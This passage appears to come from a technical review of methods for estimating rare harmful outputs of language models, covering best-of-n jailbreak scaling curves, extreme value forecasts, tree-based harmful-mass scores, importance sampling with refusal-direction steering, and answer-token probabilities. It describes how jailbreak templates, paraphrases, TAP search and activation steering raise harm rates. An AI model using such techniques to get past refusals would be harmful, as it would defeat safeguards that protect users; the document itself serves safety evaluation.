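Halder and colleagues saw the steeper decline in Llama-3.2-3B under attack, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law. They explain the difference with a simplified model from statistical physics, in which an attack string shifts probability towards unsafe outputs. Some prompts remain almost perfectly safe when this shift is weak, but none do when it is strong.

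Biroli argues that such a crossover can come from the benchmark itself, because every finite set of prompts has a hardest one. Once the number of attempts is well above 1/p for that prompt, it accounts for nearly all of the average, which then declines exponentially. In a test on 400 prompts, random subsets followed the general curve until their hardest prompt dominated the average, which took more attempts in larger subsets. The same reasoning explains the Llama 3 8B result in the earlier data.

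Judges can create a false crossover too. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs on every prompt, no prompt can have a measured harm probability below 1%, and the share of prompts with no flagged output falls exponentially as attempts increase. In Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B, the crossover came after about 100 attempts with the main judge. A manual check of 97 outputs from the 20 hardest prompts, all flagged only by this judge, found that two were harmful. With a stricter judge, the predicted crossover moved to about 20,000 attempts.

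This is a strong reason to doubt any crossover measured on a few hundred prompts with an unchecked judge, but it does not refute Halder and colleagues. Biroli did not rerun their experiments, and the theory behind the objection does not cover attacks, such as GCG, that search for a good string. The stronger model's straighter curve fits either account, because that model's hardest prompts would take longer to break. A larger benchmark with checked labels could settle the question. If the crossover moves to higher attempt counts as prompts are added, the benchmark's size is causing it. If the crossover does not move, the attack has left no prompt close to safe.

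### The barrier model

Biroli also rejects the fixed exponent and derives a different curve from a formula for the harm probability of one version of one prompt:

p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T)).

The formula comes from the physics of particles escaping over a barrier. α is the prompt's basic resistance (unrelated to the α of the Beta distribution), η is an extra barrier that differs between versions of the prompt, and T is the sampling temperature. The "min" keeps the result from exceeding 1. With α = 2 and η = 1, p is 1.8% at T = 0.5, 5.0% at T = 1 and 8.2% at T = 2. Because T does not affect α, no temperature can raise p above e^(−2), or 13.5%.

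Five numbers describe a model under a given attack. Two are the average and spread of α across prompts. For each prompt, η follows an exponential distribution, and two more are the average and spread of the logarithm of that distribution's rate. The fifth is the correlation between a prompt's α and its rate. Safety training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average α from 0.56 to 2.14, which lowered the ceiling on p for a typical prompt from 57% to 12%.

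Some evidence supports the formula itself, beyond the curve it produces. Qwen2.5-3B's internal state after it read a prompt, but before it wrote anything, predicted much of the variation in success between versions. The formula also predicted success rates at four other temperatures using only data from T = 1. Its errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version of the formula in which temperature acts on the whole barrier.

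Averaged over versions, the formula gives harm probabilities that are roughly log-normal across prompts, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. This distribution has too few nearly immune prompts to produce a power law, so the exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate. In Qwen2.5-7B, with labels from the stricter judge, Biroli measured an exponent of 0.13 at 30 attempts, 0.37 at 300 and 0.65 at 3,000. Making ten times as many attempts would leave 74% of the unbroken prompts unbroken at an exponent of 0.13, but only 22% at 0.65. No single prompt dominated the average in this range, so the size of the benchmark does not explain the rise.

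The main test fitted each curve on up to 100 versions per prompt, then used it to predict the share of prompts still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions. The table gives the typical factor by which each prediction was off, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Model and labels | Barrier model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, stricter judge | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.72 |
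| Qwen2.5-7B, stricter judge | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The barrier model also did better on prompts left out of the fit. But on a second benchmark with strict labels, all the methods were about equally accurate. Of its 200 prompts, 86 had no failures under the stricter judge, and 135 had none when a failure counted only if both judges agreed.

This is good evidence against a fixed exponent, at least for these models and this attack, but weaker evidence that testers can save computation. Biroli estimated the five numbers from 30,000 outputs per prompt, 300 from each of the 100 versions, to predict the result of 10,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues needed only 100 outputs per prompt to predict the result of 1,000 attempts.

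The long-range test also covered only two small open-weight models, and it varied the prompts by adding internal noise rather than changing the text. The smaller check, which changed characters in the text, went up to only 100 versions. Nobody has shown that the barrier model can predict failure rates over thousands of ordinary text attacks on a large commercial model.

The choice of curve may matter little for short-range forecasts. On Qwen2.5-3B, the Beta and barrier forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only after that.

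### Forecasting the worst prompt among new ones

These forecasts all concern more attempts on a fixed set of requests. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know how it will respond to requests that no tester wrote. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, to estimate the highest probability of a harmful response among many new queries.

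Extreme value theory shows that the largest values from many distributions follow similar patterns. Jones and colleagues convert each query's harm probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores follow the pattern of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard forms for maxima. Under this assumption, the highest score among n queries rises linearly with log n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

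Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a harm probability of at least 10^(−6) and the top 0.1% have at least 10^(−4). Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold step multiplies it by two-thirds again, giving −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would have a harm probability of about 1.7%, far higher than any in the test.

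For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Jones and colleagues fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their versions from before safety training. As a baseline, the team fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not only the highest. (They call this baseline log-normal, but it is −log p that has a log-normal distribution in their version, while in Biroli's model it is p.)

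The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of them must have missed badly, but the baseline's average error was a factor of about 250. The baseline also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel forecasts, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake before a release.

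The team also forecast the chance of at least one target output when the model answers each query once. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the baseline's.

### One harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harm

To measure so many small probabilities with little compute, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated them directly instead of sampling answers. For each subject, they chose one short sentence containing a harmful fact and computed the probability that the model would give exactly that sentence. This takes one pass through the model per query, but it misses every other way of conveying the same fact. They acknowledge that even a reordered version of the sentence would not count.

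The error probably matters, because the chosen sentence's share of the total harm probability is likely to vary between queries. A query that asks for a story or a table may make the exact sentence very unlikely while making a harmful answer more likely, so the query most likely to produce the sentence may not be the one most likely to produce harm.

The team's other measure that took little compute was the probability of one key word in the sentence, given all the words before it. These probabilities are larger and easier to work with, but they assume the model has already begun to comply. Refusal often depends on the opening words, as the first section explained, and this measure skips them. An attacker could exploit the measured weakness only by writing the start of the model's answer, which some services do not allow.

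In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if the key word appeared anywhere in it. The forecasts of the worst query's harm probability were off by 0.17 on average. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%. Many, but not all, of the score plots were roughly straight. These results support the method. The experiment came closer to measuring harm, but still didn't measure it directly, because a key word can also appear in a warning or a wrong answer. Better estimates of each query's harm probability, such as those Angell and colleagues obtain with importance sampling, would remove part of this weakness.

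### What would prove each forecast wrong

The best-of-n forecasts rest on different assumptions about the most resistant prompts. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts each, and the exponent at that point is 0.3. The table shows what each assumption implies at 10,000 attempts per prompt.

| Assumption about the most resistant prompts | Unbroken after 10,000 attempts | What would refute it |
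|---|---|---|
| Their number follows a fixed power law (power law, Beta) | 13% | An exponent that keeps rising on a large benchmark |
| They thin out faster than any power law, and the exponent reaches 0.6 (barrier model) | 6% | An exponent that levels off while many prompts remain |
| Every prompt has a harm probability of at least 0.1% (exponential crossover) | under 0.003% | A crossover that moves to higher attempt counts as testers add prompts |
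| A tenth of prompts can never fail | at least 10% | Confirmed harmful outputs on those prompts |

None of the published forecasts allows for the immune prompts in the last row. Such prompts can occur in practice because a top-p cut-off can reduce a harm probability to exactly zero, and a provider's filter might block certain requests every time. If the ASR based on human-checked labels stopped rising with more attempts, that would be evidence of immune prompts.

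A small test can't show which of these assumptions is right. A prompt that produced no harmful output in 100 attempts could have a harm probability of 1% or one in a billion, so the prediction for more attempts depends on the assumed curve. Predictions for attackers who learn from failed attempts also depend on an untested assumption, because all the formulas treat p as constant from one attempt to the next.

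Extreme value forecasts depend on the opposite end of the distribution, the prompts most likely to produce harm. A curve that fits the most resistant prompts perfectly could still be wrong about these, and vice versa. The Gumbel assumption would fail if the top scores stopped following a straight line as testers added queries. Even if the line stayed straight, a forecast could fail if users began sending a new kind of query, such as a newly published jailbreak. Jones and colleagues did not test such a change, because they drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean covering a million times as many.

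## Computing the probability of harmful output from the model itself

The forecasts in the previous section extrapolate from small tests by assuming a curve. People who run an open-weight model can instead read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Several research groups now use these probabilities to estimate how likely a single prompt is to produce harmful output, even when the chance is far too small for such output to appear in a practical number of samples.

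### Why nobody can add up every harmful text

For a prompt x, the harm probability within L tokens is the sum

H(x) = Σ P(y | x),

taken over every text y of at most L tokens that the judge would label harmful. Each term takes little work to compute, but there are far too many of them. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the number of possible ten-token texts at about 10^47 for GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A judge would have to label every one of them. Only when the answer is a single token, such as A or B, can a tester read the whole sum directly.

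For most of their forecasts, Jones and colleagues used a shortcut: they computed the probability of one harmful text, which is a single term in the sum over all harmful texts. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, and its harmful answers are spread evenly over a million wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 10^(−8), so the score is a million times too small. A second model with the same 1% harm probability, spread over only a hundred wordings, would score 10,000 times higher than the first. Ranking models by their scores for one fixed text can therefore also be misleading.

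### Summing over a tree of likely openings

Kapoor and colleagues sum over only the most likely outputs. Starting from the prompt, their method takes the model's most probable next tokens until they cover a share α of the probability, or until it has k tokens. It repeats this after each of those tokens, to a depth of L tokens. A judge labels the text at the end of each branch, and the method adds up the probabilities of the branches labeled harmful. It counts the probability of discarded tokens as "unknown" instead of redistributing it among the remaining branches.

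The team applied this method to the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, first as written and then wrapped in each of 18 known jailbreak templates. "Harmful mass" in the table is the total probability of the branches labelled harmful. The last column uses the worst template for each request.

| Model | Greedy ASR, plain requests | Harmful mass, plain requests | Harmful mass, worst template |
|---|---|---|---|
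| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |

Four models that look equally safe under greedy decoding differ by a factor of 100 in the probability they assign to harmful output. Mistral's is by far the highest on plain requests, but both Qwen models exceed it when the templates are used.

To check these scores against real answers, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with all 18 templates and sampled 100 full answers to each of the 540 prompts. A different judge labelled the answers. Prompts with more harmful mass tended to produce harmful answers more often, with rank correlations from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing the template with the most harmful mass for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing a template at random.

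The method is therefore useful for deciding which prompts to test first. It is less clear that its scores are harm probabilities, because the trees are small. The paper says a later set of search experiments uses the same settings as before, with α = 0.99, at most two tokens per step and a depth of eight tokens. These settings presumably apply to the table too, so each tree would have at most 256 branches, each about six words long.

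If two tokens always covered 99% of the probability, the tree would contain eight-token openings with a combined probability of at least 0.99^8, or 92%. The limit of two tokens per step removes that guarantee when more than two are plausible. If the top two tokens hold 80% of the probability at every step, for example, the tree covers only 17%. It probably misses mostly compliant answers. If compliance with harmful requests is spread over many first tokens, as the *SDialog* measurements suggest it might be, a two-branch tree will contain most refusals but only some of the compliant openings.

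The 99% threshold also hides rare harmful outputs, just as a top-p cut-off does. When a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.995, the tree drops all other first tokens, so any harmful outputs that begin with the remaining 0.5% count as zero. Sampling a hundred eight-token openings would not exclude these outputs, but it would take about 800 next-token calculations, compared with at most 255 for the tree.

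From six words, a judge can probably detect that an answer has begun to comply, but hardly ever that it contains something dangerous. Since refusals depend heavily on their first words, a compliant opening is a reasonable proxy for harm, which would explain the correlations. This proxy fails for answers that start helpfully and then refuse, and for answers that start with a warning and then give the instructions anyway.

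The search experiments fit this reading. Kapoor and colleagues used harmful mass to guide TAP, an attack that grows a branching tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weaker ones. With this guidance, TAP found a working jailbreak about as often as with its usual judge, and more often on three of four models. But when they also used harmful mass to choose which prompt to return at the end, success rates fell sharply on every model. The largest drop, from 73.3% to 31.7%, was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Unless the team switched the reasoning off, that model's first eight tokens contain none of the answer.

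### Lower bounds that hold whatever the search misses

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harmful output. The algorithm looks for harmful branches anywhere in the tree and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. This total can't exceed the sum over all harmful branches, and more computation can raise the bound but never lower it.

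The search expands the branches that best combine a high probability with an internal state resembling the model's state on known harmful answers. This resemblance is a heuristic, so it can steer the search toward the wrong branches. If it does, the algorithm finds less of the harmful output and the bound is lower, but still valid.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that if the judge labels a text harmful, it would also label every continuation of that text harmful. This lets the algorithm stop at a short harmful opening and count the probability of all its continuations at once. Without the assumption, it would have to count complete answers one by one, and any single long answer has a probability close to zero.

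A word list satisfies the assumption exactly. Three of the paper's experiments use one, defining an output as harmful if any of three listed terms appears within 128 tokens. This definition counts a warning that names one of the terms as harmful and misses dangerous answers that use none of them. Judges that read whole answers don't satisfy the assumption, because later text can change their verdict on the beginning of an answer.

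The table shows some of the bounds, all with top-k set to 10 and about a thousand tokens of computation. The prompts for the two models differ, so their columns are not comparable.

| Temperature | Phi-4 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 4 × 10^(−19) |
| 0.4 | 4 × 10^(−34) | 2 × 10^(−10) |
| 0.6 | 8 × 10^(−23) | 8 × 10^(−8) |
| 0.8 | 1 × 10^(−17) | 6 × 10^(−7) |
| 1.0 | 2 × 10^(−14) | 4 × 10^(−7) |

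Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found nothing harmful in any of these cases, so its lower bound was always zero. With top-k at 10, a harmful output could be impossible, and a new bound above zero rules this out.

However, these lower bounds are little help in estimating how likely harm is. For Phi-4 at T = 1, the lower bound is 2 × 10^(−14) and sampling gives an upper bound of 0.26 at 95% confidence, so the harm probability could be anywhere between the two. Showing that a model is safe requires a low upper bound, which this method does not provide. The bounds also do not show how harm changes with temperature. Llama's bound is slightly lower at T = 1 than at T = 0.8, but this may be because the search found a smaller part of the harm. The bounds would be most useful if they were high, since a guaranteed harm probability of even 1% would settle whether a model is fit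 to release, but the highest in the paper is about one in a million.

### Importance sampling, step by step

Angell and colleagues aim for an estimate of the whole sum. They use importance sampling, which draws outputs from a second model that produces harm often and then corrects for the difference. The second model is called the proposal. The method has four steps:

1. Build a proposal that answers the prompt harmfully much more often than the original model does.
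2. Sample n outputs from the proposal and have the judge label them.
3. Give each harmful output a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless outputs count as zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

As a formula, with Q for the proposal's probabilities and h(y) equal to 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

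(1/n) Σ h(y_i) × P(y_i | x) / Q(y_i | x).

If the proposal produces an answer 500 times as often as the original model does, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/500. This weighting makes the estimated probability of harmful output exactly right on average, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the original model can.

In an invented example, a model gives a harmful answer of type A with probability 0.0004 and one of type B with probability 0.0006, so the true harm probability is 0.001. The table compares two proposals that each produce harm half the time.

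| Output | Original model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, type A | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0.0008 |
| Harmful, type B | 0.0006 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |

A hundred samples from the original model would contain no harmful output 90% of the time. A hundred samples from the balanced proposal would contain about 50 harmful outputs, each with a weight of 0.002, which gives the correct probability of 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001. The typical error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 100,000 samples to be as accurate.

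The lopsided proposal also produces about 50 harmful outputs, but nearly all are of type A. In 90% of runs it produces no type B answer, and the estimate is about 0.0004, less than half the true value. In most of the other runs, a single type B answer appears and raises the estimate to about 0.0064. The average over many runs is still correct, but a tester does only one run and will most likely get an underestimate that looks stable.

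### Building a proposal from the model under test

A good proposal must produce harmful output often while staying close to the original model in every other way. Angell and colleagues build one by weakening the original model's tendency to refuse. They average the model's internal state over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, take the difference as a "refusal direction", and remove part of that direction while the model runs. This technique, called activation steering, requires access to the model's weights.

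Two adjustments bring the proposal closer to the original model. The first mixes the two models' token probabilities, so any output the original could produce remains possible. The second uses the steered model only for the first few tokens and then switches to the original. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under the proposal and the original, so they cancel out of the weight. This works well for refusals because the first few tokens tend to determine the rest of the response.

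The researchers choose how strongly to steer, how much to mix and when to switch by trying random combinations on a tenth of the requests. They pick the combination that assigns the most probability to the harmful outputs they find, giving more weight to those the original model is more likely to produce. They then use the same proposal for every request to that model.

They tested the method on the same 313 requests and five models as in their 10,000-sample experiment, so that they could compare its estimates with the brute-force results. Estimates from 1,000 proposal samples mostly agreed with those results, and the paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The reduction in samples doesn't account for the work of building the proposal and scoring each output under both models.

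The method also worked for failures other than answering dangerous requests. On leading questions designed to draw out flattery (20 questions) or invented facts (another 20), it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was the rarer failure.

### How far the estimates can be checked

The comparison with brute force leaves out every request that produced no harmful output in 10,000 samples, so it tests the method only on probabilities of around one in 10,000 and above. Even in that range, the brute-force estimates are imprecise. For a request with one harmful output in 10,000 samples, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of harm runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%.

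Some of the published estimates are far smaller. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful output is 5 × 10^(−12). To see ten such outputs, a tester would need about two trillion samples, more than 100,000 times as many as the team generated for its largest experiment. Nobody can check an estimate this small by sampling, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

First, as the lopsided proposal shows, an estimate includes only the kinds of harm that the proposal happened to produce, so a very small value may mean that the main route to harm is missing. In the same results, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on that request is exactly zero, which cannot be the true value if the team sampled at T = 1 with no cut-off, as in its other tests.

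The second is the judge. In the invented example, a refusal has a weight of 2, a thousand times the weight of a truly harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in a hundred samples, the estimate rises by 0.02, to about 20 times the true value. With enough samples, importance sampling therefore converges on the same figure as brute force, which includes the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 100,000, that figure is about 10^(−5), however safe the model is. An estimate of 10^(−12) is possible only because the judge made no such mistake in the few hundred or few thousand outputs it labelled.

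Yang and colleagues address the checking problem by choosing events whose probability they can establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Their collection has more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 10^(−9), on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They retrain the model to make the event more common instead of steering it. A penalty limits how far the retrained model, or proposal, can shift when its importance weights become too uneven. The training needs no examples of the event.

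For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 128 samples from the trained proposal usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. On the events that were easiest to verify, with probabilities between 10^(−7) and 10^(−9), the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. This is good evidence that importance sampling can estimate very small probabilities. But the tests only checked whether a token appeared, so they include no judge errors, and harmful answers may take many more forms than the events tested.

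In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the proposal. They generate many answers from the original model in parallel and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely each seems to end in harm. They then copy answers in groups with few and drop some from groups with many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

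For example, suppose 98 of 100 unfinished answers look like refusals and two look promising, each with a weight of 0.01. The method might continue with 50 of each kind. The 50 refusals would then share a weight of 0.98, and the 50 promising answers would share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If 25 of the promising answers and none of the refusals end in harm, the estimate is 25 × 0.0004, or 1%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, and report that it is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on both small and large models. Testers can also change the definition of harm afterwards and reuse the same answers, whereas a proposal built for one kind of harm may cover another badly. But the method can copy only what it has already generated, so it should work best when an answer becomes harmful gradually, over many tokens. If the first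 token determines whether the answer is harmful, and the harmful token has a probability of one in a million, a few thousand parallel answers will almost never include it.

### What harmless rewording does

Once an estimate takes hundreds of samples instead of tens of thousands, it is practical to compare many versions of each request. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, with no attempt to get around a refusal. The table gives the estimated harm probabilities for two of the requests.

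| Request and model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Belittling someone over their gender, Phi-4 | 5 × 10^(−12) | 0.0015 |
| Belittling someone over their gender, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^(−7) | 0.0014 |
| Belittling someone over their gender, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobia, Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^(−7) | 0.19 |
| Spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^(−7) | 0.28 |
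| Spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The right-hand column shows the highest of 25 uncertain estimates, which is likely to be too high, and the smallest values on the left may be too low. To check the pattern, the team drew fresh samples from the original models. It sent each of 100 requests 100 times in the original wording and 100 times in the wording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both wordings had the same number of attempts, so the difference comes from the wording.

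Some rewordings also changed the meaning slightly. A request for household cleaners to poison a neighbour's dog with became a question about which cleaners might poison the dog, which a worried neighbour could also ask. A model that answers the question more readily is not necessarily making a mistake. The published examples mostly keep the harmful purpose, but a few such shifts would exaggerate the effect.

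Suppose Llama's users asked the xenophobia question in 25 equally common ways, one with a 28% probability of harmful output and the rest with probabilities close to that of the original wording. The average would be about 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the probability for the original wording. Almost all the risk would come from one phrasing, which a benchmark with one version of each request would probably miss.

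### From tested prompts to new ones

A developer can use estimates for many prompts to predict the worst case among prompts that nobody has tested. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 99.9% of the tested prompts have a harm probability of 10% or less, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next thousand prompts will exceed 10%. This calculation assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

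Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 reworded requests. They estimated F from a random 30%, and the predictions closely matched the results for the other 70% at several thresholds. This was an easy test because a random split puts some of the 25 rewordings of nearly every request in each part, so the formula had to predict results for new wordings of requests already used to estimate F. Putting all the rewordings of a request in the same part would have shown whether the formula can also predict results for new requests.

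This version of the formula also cannot extrapolate beyond the worst prompt in the test, because above that point F equals 1 and the predicted risk is zero. Jones and colleagues' forecasts can, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates as input to those forecasts.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

An output can be rare because the model seldom gives it in response to a particular prompt, or because only a few prompts lead to it. In the second case, the model may produce the output every time it gets one of those prompts, but repeatedly sampling other prompts will never reveal it. The overall failure rate combines both kinds of rarity, since it is the average probability of harm over all the prompts that people might send.

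Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the small share of prompts that lead to a given next token. To keep the problem simple, they set the temperature to zero, so that every prompt had exactly one output, and generated prompts at random from a set recipe, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They chose tokens for which the share lay between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), and measured the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 prompts. The models were tiny, with one to four layers.

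One approach, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the token and reweights them. This is much like searching for jailbreaks, and it fails when the search finds nothing. The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such a prompt. It records the model's internal state on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to those states, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate and that both approaches beat ordinary sampling. They remained interested in extrapolation because a probability can be easy to calculate even when searching for an example is hopeless. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, for instance, but the probability of that output is simple to work out.

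*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied the same models and tokens again, and its results make that ranking less certain. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the token, so its estimate was exactly zero. The earlier study had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

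The new paper adds a method that estimates the rare event's probability in stages. It starts with a large set of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each of eight stages, the estimate is 0.1^8, or 10^(−8). When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, the best extrapolation method from 2024 did better because it tends to overestimate.

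The choice of scoring rule matters for safety testing because a developer deciding on a release would usually prefer an estimate that is ten times too high to one that is ten times too low, and importance sampling mostly errs by underestimating. But the evidence comes from models far smaller than any in public use, and the reference values are also rough. For a probability of 10^(−9), 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four hits, which gives a typical error of 48%.

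### Reasoning models and conversations

Angell and colleagues tested only single questions to models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and they give limited computing power as the reason. They do provide formulas for harder cases. For a reasoning model, each output consists of a chain of reasoning r followed by an answer a, and many different chains can lead to the same answer. The harm probability is therefore a double sum,

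H(x) = Σ_a Σ_r P(r, a | x),

over all harmful answers and all the reasoning that could come before them. If the judge reads only the answer, its job stays the same. The weight, however, must include the probability of every reasoning token as well.

Yang and colleagues explain that long outputs make the weights unstable because each weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose the proposal's token probabilities differ from the original's by about 5% in a random direction. Over 100 tokens, the differences largely cancel, and a typical weight is off by a factor of about 1.6. Over 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 150, so a handful of outputs would determine the estimate.

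Switching back to the original model after a short opening would prevent this, but only if the opening still determines the outcome. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that a model's state at the first reasoning token already predicts refusal, which is encouraging. Switching back would not help with harm that emerges late in a long chain of reasoning.

In a conversation, the user's messages vary as well as the model's. Angell and colleagues propose estimating the risk over several turns by having another model play the user. The probabilities of the simulated user's messages cancel out of the weights, because they come from the same simulator whichever model is answering. But the result still depends on how realistic the simulator is. A simulated user that stops after one refusal will produce a much lower harm probability than one that keeps rephrasing the request. For agents that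 run code or use other software, a tester would also have to simulate what the code and software return.

Safety guarantees weaken quickly over many turns. If a method guarantees only that each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, the guarantee for a 200-turn conversation is 0.99^200, or 13%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by grouping the states of a conversation and bounding the risk within and between groups. Its guarantee is about twice as high, which in this example would still be little more than a quarter.

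## Whether answer-token probabilities match what models go on to do

The methods in the previous section spend most of their computation on the many texts a model might write. A tester can avoid this by asking a question that the model can answer with one token. Suppose a prompt describes a harmful action and asks the model to choose between A, carry out the action, and B, refuse. The tester runs the model once, reads the logits of the two letters and takes the difference, called the margin:

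d = z_A − z_B.

At T = 1, the probability of the harmful choice is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

At temperature 1, a margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a margin of −5 gives 0.007. At any other temperature T, the tester first divides the margin d by T.

Measuring this answer-token probability takes one pass through the model, with no sampling or judge. It can also show differences between prompts whose sampled rates are all zero. If one prompt has a margin of −8 and another has a margin of −14, a hundred sampled choices for each would probably include no harmful ones, even though the harmful choice is about 400 times as likely for the first prompt as for the second.

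The formula ignores every token except A and B. Suppose the harmful answer, A, has probability 0.02, B has 0.01, and "I", the start of a written refusal, has 0.95. The formula gives a 67% preference for harm, although the model would almost always decline to choose. A larger assumption is that a model that picks A would also carry out the action if it had the chance.

Answer-token probabilities can accurately measure a model's preferences among a menu of options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the formula for these probabilities is the same as a standard economic model of consumer choice. Its researchers trained a model to have a known level of risk aversion, then recovered that level from the model's logits on menus it had not seen. They describe the result as the preference a model has before it reasons. The experiment does not establish whether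 that preference also governs what the model does outside the menu.

### Early evidence of a mismatch

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways to measure which words and sentences a model favours. The first is to read the probabilities directly, for instance those of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The second is to put the phrase inside a question about which word should come next and read the probabilities of the answers. In four experiments on six models, direct readings usually did as well as the question method or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction.

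Their result favours reading probabilities over asking questions, but a forced choice about a harmful action is itself a question, even when it is scored by the probability of each answer. The probability that a model answers A is not the probability that it would take the action A describes, just as the probability that it names "are" when asked for the next word is not the probability that it writes "are" when continuing the sentence.

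Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the most probable option letter often differed from the answer the model wrote. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions on public issues, with the options in ten different orders, and used a trained classifier to identify the choice in each written answer. The mismatch rate was 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Some written answers were refusals, and others opened with a word such as "Sure".

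Written answers and first-token probabilities also disagreed on factual questions. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on a knowledge benchmark by its written answers and 34.9% by its first-token probabilities. It refused every question in the benchmark's section on moral scenarios, but comparing only the probabilities of the answer letters would still have given a choice for each one.

### What newer models show

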